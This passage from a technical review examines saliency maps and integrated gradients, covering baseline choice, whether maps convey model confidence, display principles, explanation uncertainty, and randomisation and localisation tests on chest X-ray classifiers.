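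Work from 2026 has not found a universal answer. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the path so that large structures appear before fine detail. On 500 ImageNet photographs, ordinary integrated gradients had a DiffID score, which measures faithfulness, of 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The new method's scores stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. A different path can therefore make a trained network's maps less sensitive to the baseline, but these results do not show that it removes the photograph from a random network's map.

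*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with another modified version of integrated gradients and found that their effects depended on the network and followed no systematic pattern. For one network, a baseline made by shuffling parts of the photograph did worse than the zero baseline on one score (0.549 against 0.591) and better on another (0.913 against 0.891).

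### The baseline as part of the question

Defenders of integrated gradients reply that pixels matching the baseline colour are meant to get zero attribution, because something that is missing should get no credit for the score. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says an explicit baseline may be an advantage because it makes clear the question behind the map, but warns that an average state that never occurs in reality may be problematic. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) allows any image as the baseline, depending on what the user wants to know, but prefers an all-zero one for pictures.

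This is a good defence of the attributions. They divide up the difference between the network's scores for the input and the baseline, and a pixel that is the same in both images cannot account for any of that difference. The attributions of a random network divide up its score difference just as correctly.

The defence works less well for the map, which does not display the baseline. A doctor looking at an X-ray wants to know why the network reported a collapsed lung in this patient, not how the film differs from a black rectangle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the resulting confusion as one between "important to the model" and "not equal to zero". Naming the baseline beside the map would make the comparison clear to the doctor, but the map would still show bones as bright and air as dark.

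## Should the picture show how confident the model is, and can it?

Integrated gradients divide up the difference between a network's score for a picture and its score for the baseline. Even when this difference is tiny, the map can look as vivid as any other, so a viewer may assume that the network found strong evidence. This is a good reason to show the size of the attributions, but brightness still wouldn't measure confidence, because the two often don't match.

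### A vivid map of almost nothing

Suppose a random network with ten classes gives every class a probability of about 0.1, both for the picture and for the baseline. By completeness, the attributions for any class then add up to about zero. Sundararajan and Taly made this point alongside their objections to the rank correlations. They printed the sum of the attributions for the digit's original label under each map of a handwritten digit. As they randomised the network from the output layer downwards, the score for that label dropped and the sums approached zero.

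The maps did not fade, because the software stretched each one over the full brightness range. The table shows this effect for three pixels and two networks. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, network A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Attributions, network B | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.0096 |
| Brightness with per-image scaling, A or B | 128 | 255 | 26 | |
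| Brightness of B on A's scale | 1 | 3 | 0 | |

If the output is a probability, model A's output rose by 0.96 between the baseline and the picture, while model B's rose by less than 0.01. Scaling each map separately makes the two maps identical, but B's map would look black on A's scale.

Adebayo and colleagues contend that losing the sum does not affect how people perceive the maps. With per-image scaling, this is necessarily true because the picture no longer contains that information. Viewers might still notice the difference in another display.

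Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, kept the colour scale fixed while they randomised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In their example, the integrated gradients map became almost blank. A blank map is hard to mistake for a vivid one, although they did not test viewers. The guided backpropagation map of the same photograph became noisy. Guided backpropagation lacks completeness, so its attributions do not have to shrink when the score does.

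### Why size is a poor measure of confidence

The falling sums depend partly on how the researchers drew the random weights. Sundararajan and Taly used a standard deviation of 0.01, and weights that small are enough on their own to push a network's scores towards zero. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights in each of four layers by 10 multiplies every score and attribution by 10,000. The network is as random as before, but its attributions are now large, and a softmax would turn its scores into much more confident probabilities.

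Positive and negative attributions can also cancel. Suppose the attributions of 224 × 224 pixels are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The absolute value of their sum is, on average, 1/224 of the sum of their absolute values. A map can therefore be bright all over, even on a shared scale, when the score has hardly moved.

The baseline matters too. The table gives four invented cases in which the output is the probability of the class being explained.

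| Case | Picture | Baseline | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, low-scoring baseline | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Confident, high-scoring baseline | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unsure, low-scoring baseline | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unsure, high-scoring baseline | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

A black baseline could produce the second case in a network that treats black as a sign of melanoma. The network may give melanoma a probability close to 1, but its attributions add up to only 0.05 because it also gives the baseline a high probability of melanoma.

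Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes measuring how neutral a baseline is by the entropy of the network's output, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so Tan searches for an input that maximises it. If the search succeeds for a network with ten classes, every class has a probability of 0.1 at the baseline. The attributions then add up to the predicted probability minus 0.1, which is 0.85 for a prediction of 0.95.

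Tan tested the idea on artificial tabular data whose relevant features were known. Integrated gradients came closest to the correct attributions when the baseline was near the point of highest entropy. For MNIST, nobody knows the correct map, so Tan combined the maps of several methods as a substitute, which is weaker evidence. In two of the four MNIST networks, the entropy peaked far from zero, so an all-zero baseline was not neutral. However, high entropy does not guarantee that an input contains no information, since a picture that is half cat and half dog could also leave a two-class network undecided.

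### Scores before and after the softmax

The sum of the attributions also depends on which output they explain. The raw class scores that enter the softmax, called logits, do not measure confidence on their own. Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of 10 and 9.9 for one picture, and 3 and −2 for another. The probability of the first class is 52 percent for the first picture and 99 percent for the second. If the baseline's logit for that class is zero, the attributions add up to 10 for the first picture and 3 for the second, so the less confident prediction has the larger sum.

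Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from picture to picture. If that amount is a function g(x), each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can have any pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They suggest a logit may partly reflect how typical a picture is of its class. A typical picture of an ambiguous object could then have high logits for several classes.

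Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that a pixel that raises all logits equally has no effect on the probabilities but can look bright in a map of one logit. Two training runs could even produce networks that give the same probabilities around a given picture but have logit maps that rank two pixels in opposite orders. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer to explain the softmax output.

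A saliency map made from the plain gradient of a probability can show confidence in reverse. For two classes, the gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the other factors stay the same, the map is brightest when the network is least certain.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves a general version for Grad-CAM, before the final ReLU:

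E_c(probability) = p_c Σₖ pₖ (E_c − E_k)

Here c is the class being explained, the sum runs over all other classes k, and E_c and E_k are the maps of their logits. Subtracting the other classes' maps is useful. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. But when p_c approaches 1, every other p_k approaches 0 and the probability map vanishes.

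This happened with a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, which ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability map failed to highlight the animal. Per-image scaling should have removed the tiny common factor, so the failure probably came from limited numerical precision. Cai fixes this by explaining the logit plus the logarithm of the probability. The resulting maps highlight the axolotl and still leave out the boxer, but the size of their values depends on the logit again.

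Integrated gradients avoid much of this problem because their path includes the part where the probability rises. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend using probabilities for integrated gradients and logits for Grad-CAM. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite, with integration-based methods doing better with logits and methods related to Grad-CAM doing better with probabilities. The recommendations are based on mathematical properties, while the benchmark measured performance, so neither settles which output to display, but readers at least need to know which one the map explains.

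Even a well-chosen output cannot show whether a network's confidence is justified. Training a network on shuffled labels usually pushes the probability of a memorised label towards 1, so the attributions for a training picture could add up to nearly 1 even though the label is meaningless. The probabilities for new pictures need not fall to chance level either. A softmax probability is calibrated only if predictions made with, say, 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, and completeness does not ensure this.

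If the output and the baseline are known, the signed sum of the attributions shows how much the score changed from the baseline to the input, and the individual attributions show how the method divided that change. If all the attributions are tiny, there was little change to explain. A viewer cannot infer from tiny attributions that the network is random or unsure, or from large ones that it is trained or right.

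### Four principles for a single map

In their 2019 paper on visualising attributions, Sundararajan and colleagues set out four principles:

- Graphical integrity: brightness is proportional to attribution, and positive and negative values have different colours.
- Coverage: a large share of the important features is visible.
- Morphological clarity: highlighted features have clear shapes instead of looking like noise.
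- Layer separation: the viewer can see both the attributions and the original picture.

The principles can conflict. Making brightness proportional to attribution can leave most of the total attribution invisible, as in the fireboat map. Across three methods, showing 80 percent of the total would take around 150,000 of a picture's roughly one million pixels.

In the fireboat map, the highest attribution was about 25 times that of the faintest pixel needed to cover 75 percent of the total positive attribution. If the highest value is drawn at a brightness of 255, that faint pixel is drawn at about 10, which looks black. Capping the values at the 99th percentile cut the ratio to 5 and raised the faint pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible.

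Sundararajan and colleagues make shapes clearer by filling small holes in the highlighted areas and removing stray specks. They can then draw only the outlines of the regions with the most attribution, which leaves the photograph visible. They warn that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, so cleaning the map can make it less faithful.

They tested these choices with five board-certified ophthalmologists, who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Each photograph went to two of the five, who first made a diagnosis from the photograph alone, then saw two displays of the same attributions side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment.

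The first comparison used 87 photographs to test the plain linear display against a clipped one. The doctors preferred the plain display by about 2 to 1, although it missed important features more often. The clipped display more often highlighted irrelevant features. The clipping was harsher than in the fireboat example, with a cap at the 95th percentile and everything below the 30th set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues think it was probably too aggressive. The result is therefore weak evidence about a cap at the 99th percentile.

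The second comparison covered 51 photographs, and the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped display, again by about 2 to 1. In 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines, the doctors said the outlines had missed important features. The study did not compare outlines with the plain display.

The study shows that rendering alone can change which map a doctor finds useful. It measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy, and a doctor may prefer a map because it agrees with the diagnosis already made. All the maps came from a trained network, so the results cannot show whether any of these displays would reveal that a network was random.

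The principles also keep per-image scaling. Sundararajan and colleagues assign the full brightness of 255 to each map's highest attribution. Two maps with very different totals can then look the same, even if the proportions within each map are correct. Capping each map at a percentile of its own values has the same drawback.

### Displays that keep the size

Signed colours reveal some of the cancellation that a map of absolute values hides. If strong positive and negative attributions cover a picture in equal amounts, the viewer can see that the bright areas do not all support the class. But showing both signs clutters the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues found that negative attributions often lie right beside positive ones, probably on the other side of an edge, and add little for the viewer. Sometimes, however, a whole feature counts against the class. The researchers recommend showing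 experts both signs at first and dropping the negative ones only if they prove mostly redundant.

A shared scale with a colour bar would make network B's map in the example above almost black. A developer could set the scale's upper limit from the attributions of many pictures. But a shared scale makes the coverage problem worse. If a second picture had attributions a tenth as large as the fireboat's, the pixel with a brightness of 10 would drop to 1. That map would need a second view with its own scale, clearly labelled as magnified.

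A shared scale also requires the attributions to be comparable. Logits from two networks may have different scales even if the networks make the same predictions. Resolution also matters. A 1024 × 1024 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 256 × 256 image, so when the same score difference is divided among them, the average attribution is a sixteenth as large, although the network is no less confident.

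Printing the score beside the map avoids these problems. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each map with the class and its score, and saying whether the colours distinguish positive from negative attributions. For integrated gradients, the label should also give the baseline's score. A viewer who reads "Fireboat: 0.95, baseline: 0.90" can see why the attributions are small. The label takes little space, but a viewer may look only at the picture, and the printed probability may be badly calibrated.

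Another option is to build confidence into the map. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) does this for detectors of fake images, using networks whose weights vary randomly from one prediction to the next. Its maps resemble Grad-CAM's, but each feature's weight is multiplied by the network's confidence and averaged over many predictions, so confident predictions count for more. If all the predictions are equally confident, however, the whole map is multiplied by the same factor, which per-image scaling removes.

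### How certain is the explanation itself?

A network can be confident of its prediction while the attributions remain uncertain. If ten equally accurate networks all classify a picture as a truck with 99 percent probability, one may rely on the wheels and another on the road. Researchers estimate this explanation uncertainty by computing the map several times with slightly different networks. For pixel i and T maps, with Aᵢₜ as the attribution in map t, the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation are

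μᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Aᵢₜ

σᵢ = √((1/T) Σₜ (Aᵢₜ − μᵢ)²)

CVᵢ = σᵢ / μᵢ

*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) compares four ways to obtain the different networks. An ensemble consists of networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off random units at each prediction, DropConnect removes random weights, and Flipout draws the weights from a learned distribution. The paper shows the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation as three separate maps.

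Each of these maps needs careful reading. Suppose four networks give one pixel attributions of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and another pixel 0.002, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.001. The coefficient of variation is 0.2 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so the second looks far more uncertain, even though all four of its attributions are negligible.

The standard deviation has the opposite bias, since large attributions usually vary more. In their deletion test, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro removed pixels in order of either their mean or their standard deviation and measured the class score as they went, so a lower result means that influential pixels were removed sooner. For integrated gradients with ensembles on CIFAR-10, the average result over the ten classes is 0.61 when pixels are ordered by mean and 0.57 when they are ordered by standard deviation. Ranking pixels by uncertainty therefore identified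 influential ones at least as well as ranking them by importance, which suggests that the bias is strong.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that guided backpropagation gives the most certain explanations, based on high means and low standard deviations in the relevant parts of example pictures. This is a weak reason to trust the method, because agreement between maps is evidence of stability rather than faithfulness. Guided backpropagation depends little on a network's later layers, so different networks should produce similar maps.

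In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, the same two researchers adapted the randomisation tests to explanation uncertainty. It should rise as they randomise more of a network's weights, and it should be higher for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained properly. They tested this with a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight features.

| Source of variation | Guided backpropagation, weights | Guided backpropagation, labels | LIME, weights | LIME, labels |
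|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Ensembles did best, but this result comes from tabular housing data, not pictures. According to the paper's abstract, ensembles also pass with integrated gradients, but the paper contains no test of this.

For pictures, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested only dropout, on CIFAR-10, and counted both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation as passing. This verdict is doubtful for integrated gradients. They measured how similar the standard deviation maps were before and after randomisation, and a fall in similarity does not show that uncertainty rose. In their example, the standard deviation became almost blank along with the mean, probably because the spread of the attributions shrinks when the attributions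 do. The measured uncertainty therefore fell when it should have risen, and a viewer could take the nearly blank uncertainty map as a sign of a reliable explanation when the network is random. After label shuffling, the standard deviation maps still had an average similarity of 0.89 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines methods that explain a prediction by selecting the most influential regions of a picture. For pictures unlike the training data, the explanations became unstable and often selected redundant regions. The researchers added an uncertainty estimate, based on gradients in each layer, to the selection.

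Other researchers instead map which pixels make the network uncertain. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* also produces such maps. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) maps where evidence is missing and where it conflicts, which a single probability cannot distinguish. A bright pixel in an uncertainty map adds to the network's doubt, so a viewer who mistakes the map for an ordinary saliency map would draw the wrong conclusion. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) argues that evaluating these maps requires several measures.

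Model confidence and explanation uncertainty can still be related. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) studies random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and gives each feature a range of attributions instead of one number. It measures confidence by the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The ranges tended to be wider when this gap was smaller. Whether the same holds for image networks depends on the attribution method. A guided backpropagation map can stay stable even when a network gives two classes similar probabilities, because the map hardly depends on which class it explains.

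## Do saliency maps on radiographs depend on the model that reads them?

The best-known randomisation tests used photographs and handwritten digits. On radiographs, it is harder to see whether a map depends on the model. A chest X-ray has strong edges along the ribs, heart and diaphragm, which are in roughly the same place in every patient. A method that traces edges or multiplies by pixel values will therefore produce a chest-like map, whatever diagnosis it is supposed to explain. Signs of disease are often smaller and fainter than these structures, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline can leave out dark signs.

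A saliency map may highlight the right area only because of where the disease occurs. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs in every patient will often overlap with a radiologist's marks, even if the network has learned nothing about pneumonia.

### A threshold set by other patients

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, with outlines around each pneumothorax, and the other has 14,863 images, with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The researchers trained an Inception v3 network on each collection and measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The two networks reached 0.889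 and 0.936, and both fell to 0.5, which is chance, when fully randomised.

The team used cascading randomisation and compared the maps by structural similarity (SSIM). They set the pass threshold by averaging the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair showing two different X-rays. A method passes if it produces maps of the same X-ray from the trained and fully random networks and their SSIM is below this threshold.

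| Method | Pneumothorax | Threshold | Pneumonia | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.173 (pass) | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (fail) | 0.314 | 0.253 (pass) | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.230 (fail) | 0.212 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (fail) | 0.501 | 0.324 (pass) | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (pass) | 0.435 | 0.369 (pass) | 0.542 |
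| XRAI | 0.814 (fail) | 0.631 | 0.723 (fail) | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (pass) | 0.359 | 0.234 (pass) | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (pass) | 0.627 | 0.494 (pass) | 0.564 |

Some of these results were close. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 and Grad-CAM by 0.005, while the plain gradient failed by 0.011. The standard deviations were between about 0.05 and 0.1, so another sample of 50 pairs might have reversed all three.

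The threshold also differs by method. On pneumonia, smoothed integrated gradients passed with a similarity of 0.324, while ordinary integrated gradients failed with 0.230. The smoothed maps of different patients were very alike, which raised the threshold to 0.600. Shared anatomy therefore makes the test more lenient for methods that reproduce it. A method that produced the same map for every patient would have a threshold of 1 and would pass if randomisation changed the map at all.

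This helps to explain why guided backpropagation passed here after failing in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Adebayo and colleagues set no such threshold and judged the maps by how much of the original remained. Since unrelated noise has an SSIM of about zero, values of 0.355 and 0.234 would still indicate considerable shared structure. Arun and colleagues, whose team included Adebayo, also kept the signs of the attributions and judged the method only on the last step of randomisation. Guided backpropagation stayed above the threshold until the lowest layer was random. This fits its known dependence on the early layers, which a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had concealed. Passing therefore does not show that the maps reflect the later layers, which turn local details into a diagnosis.

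*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) examined networks that read X-rays of bones and joints. Integrated gradients and XRAI, which had failed on both chest datasets, passed the sensitivity test, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. No method met all four criteria for trustworthiness in either study. Whether a method passes seems to depend on the combination of method, network, images and threshold, so a hospital cannot assume that a result for one product holds for another.

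### Matching the radiologist's marks without training

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched the radiologists' marks, using the area under the precision-recall curve. For comparison, they averaged all the marks in the training and validation images into a single mask and used it for every patient. This mask depends on neither a classifier nor the patient's X-ray, yet only XRAI scored higher.

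| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods, lowest to highest | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| Same average mask for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the marked region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The researchers also scored the random networks' maps. For pneumonia, the random network's SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients maps matched the radiologists' boxes better than the trained network's did. There was no significant difference for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Someone who checks these maps against a radiologist's boxes could therefore approve a network with random weights.

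XRAI matched the marks best but failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Its pneumothorax maps had an SSIM of 0.643 between two separately trained Inception networks and 0.814 between a trained and a random network. For SmoothGrad, the figures were 0.176 and 0.565. With both methods, a trained network's map was more similar to a random network's map than to another trained network's. XRAI takes its segments from the radiograph, which explains why both of its values are high, but not why the second is higher.

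### The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared how well saliency maps and radiologists locate findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 X-rays to provide the reference. Three others independently outlined the findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers tested seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion.

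Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best. But its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24 percent worse than the radiologists', and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29 percent less often. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, though, consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Radiologists disagree about boundaries too, and their best average overlap was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

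The gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 percent worse. Its low resolution is a likely reason. Stretching a 14 × 14 grid over a 2,000 × 2,000 pixel X-ray makes each cell about 143 pixels wide. A small nodule can disappear inside one cell, and two separate patches of disease can merge into one bright area.

Saliency maps from more recent networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5 percent of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1 percent with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8 percent for the radiologists.

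Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's overlap increased with the model's confidence. The rank correlation was weak across all findings (0.285) and higher for pneumothorax (0.734), but the pneumothorax figure comes from only 11 cases. Part of the correlation is a result of the procedure, because the researchers blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a chosen level, so every finding the network missed automatically got an overlap of zero. In a second analysis, they blanked no maps and checked only whether the brightest point fell inside the outline. This correlated positively with confidence for four of the ten findings. They suggest that the maps may be safer to use when a positive prediction is confident. But even a strong correlation would concern only the position of the bright area, not its brightness.

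### Whose fault is a badly placed map?

Saporta and colleagues stress that poor localisation can have two causes. The network may rely on the wrong part of the X-ray, in which case a faithful map should highlight that part. Or the network may rely on the disease, but the saliency method misrepresents what the network used. A hospital that blamed the network in the second case would reject a sound model.

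A network might recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by its drainage tube. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube lies outside the outline of the pneumothorax. A saliency map that correctly highlighted the tube would therefore score worse than one that wrongly highlighted the lung.

In the benchmark, the network detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's overlap with them was only 0.163. The overlap is probably low because Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to outline thin tubes. But the network could also have recognised seriously ill patients by their posture and inferred the tubes from that.

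To separate the two causes, researchers need to know what the network used, which they can find out by editing the image. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) takes X-rays on which experts have marked a finding, edits the marked region, and keeps only the cases in which the edit shows that this region drove the model's prediction. If a map highlights something else in one of these cases, the attribution method is at fault. Because the benchmark excludes cases in which the model used a shortcut, it can't show whether a method would reveal one.

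### Changing the X-ray instead of the network

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, kept the network fixed and changed the image, the reverse of a randomisation test. They reasoned that a map should change when the prediction changes, which they call sensitivity, and stay the same when the prediction does, which they call robustness.

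Their measure is the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC). For each image i, they compare the predictions pᵢ and p′ᵢ and the maps mᵢ and m′ᵢ before and after a small alteration:

PSC = correlation, over all images, of D(pᵢ, p′ᵢ) with D(mᵢ, m′ᵢ)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. A PSC of 1 means that changes in the maps increase exactly linearly with changes in the predictions, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The PSC does not depend on the scale of the changes. If the predictions for three images change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and their maps by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the PSC is 1, although no viewer would notice the changes in the maps.

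To test sensitivity, Zhang and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse a network's prediction but keep its saliency map the same. They tested seven saliency methods on two networks trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, which means the networks almost always gave healthy images higher disease scores than diseased ones. The maps changed little, with an average SSIM of at least 0.76. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1 to 2 percent. The highest PSC is given as 0.25 in the abstract and 0.26 in the results table.

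In the robustness test, the researchers did the reverse, keeping the predictions the same while pulling each map towards an irrelevant square in the top right-hand corner. The AUROC stayed at 0.88, but the new maps resembled the square more than they resembled the original maps. The highest PSC was 0.12 (0.13 in the table), but a correlation means little when one of the two quantities barely changes, so the displaced maps are better evidence than the coefficient.

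Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor. They had no access to its network, so they used three networks of their own to alter the X-rays, then ran the prototype on the altered images. Its average AUROC over four findings fell by 8.6 percent, while its maps stayed nearly the same, with an SSIM above 0.88. The altered images affected the prototype far less than the researchers' own networks. If most of the prototype's probabilities changed only a little, the stable maps are less surprising. Even so, a vendor's system can become less accurate with little visible change in its maps.

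After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two radiologists tried to pick the altered X-ray in 270 pairs of original and altered images. The one with 15 years of experience was right 121 times (44.8 percent) and the one with two years 63 times (23.3 percent). Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts find the alterations difficult to spot and that experience may help. Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so the first result is compatible with guessing, but the second is far too low. Unless the less experienced radiologist left many pairs unanswered, they must have noticed a difference and usually mistaken the original for the altered image. The study therefore shows that the radiologists could not identify the altered images, but not that the alterations were invisible.

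All these images come from a deliberate search for failures. They show that a saliency map can fail to reflect the model's prediction, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary X-rays. The findings matter most where someone might tamper with images, or where people treat a normal-looking map as proof that the prediction is sound.

### How maps helped to find shortcuts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. In the training data, the images with COVID-19 came from publications and websites, while those without it came from a single US hospital, so the networks could predict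 the disease from anything that distinguished the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as baselines, to see what the networks relied on. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but often also the diaphragm, the corners of the image, arrows added for publication, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

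DeGrave and colleagues also tested the model on altered X-rays. In one pair, they exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image (odds about 280 times lower) and rose by 13.85 for the negative one (about a million times higher). Of 1,000 exchanges of random patches of the same size, hardly any had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the prediction significantly. A separate generative network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, often added or removed the markers.

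The marker experiment is essential because the multiplier can make white letters stand out even in a random network's map. The researchers formed a hypothesis from the map and confirmed it by swapping the markers.

Maps are most useful for finding a shortcut when it occupies a small area away from the disease and the viewer can recognise it. Seeing the same odd highlight in many patients also helps, since a single one could be noise. Other shortcuts can be spread across the whole chest, where a map that highlights them looks like one that highlights disease. These may include a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise, even in images from new hospitals.

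What a saliency map shows also depends on its resolution. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient-based maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the researchers treat as possible shortcuts and which someone who had seen only the Grad-CAM maps could have missed.

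### A map can depend on the model and still not reveal its errors

It is easier to find a shortcut in a dataset with saliency maps than to tell whether the network is wrong about one patient. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps help detect such individual errors, using 25,554 X-rays from the US hospital that supplied their training images, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

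Their maps do depend on the networks. When the researchers randomised only the final classification layer, the rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for the DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the vision transformer. For the DenseNet, this follows from how the network computes its score. It averages each of its last feature maps Aₖ over the P cells of the grid, multiplies the averages by learned weights wₖ and adds a constant b:

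S(x) = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/P) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

The gradient of the class score S(x) with respect to each cell of the feature map Aₖ is wₖ/P, so this is also the weight Grad-CAM gives that feature map. Before the final ReLU, the values in the Grad-CAM map add up to S(x) − b. Chapagai and colleagues call the Grad-CAM map an exact rearrangement of the class score. It shows where in the grid the score came from, but it is not independent evidence that the score is right.

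A saliency map's layout might still reveal errors, for example if wrong predictions came with highlights outside the body. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the image. They tested whether this concentration distinguished correct from incorrect predictions that a finding was present. Between 47 and 66 percent of these predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital. The table gives the AUROC for the DenseNet, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The confidence margin is how far the network's output is from its threshold for reporting a finding.

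| X-rays from | Concentration of the map | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and less than the margin did. Combining the two did not help. At the training hospital, predictions were slightly more often wrong when the map concentrated more on the chest, so the combined error detector gave concentration a negative weight. The relationship was reversed in Hanoi, where including the map lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. Across both networks and all sites, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the map to a detector calibrated at the training hospital.

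How much a saliency map concentrates on the chest is a crude measure, since a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the disease. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but a hospital that wants automatic warnings needs a measure that works on radiographs where the disease hasn't been marked.

### Models that answer questions about X-rays

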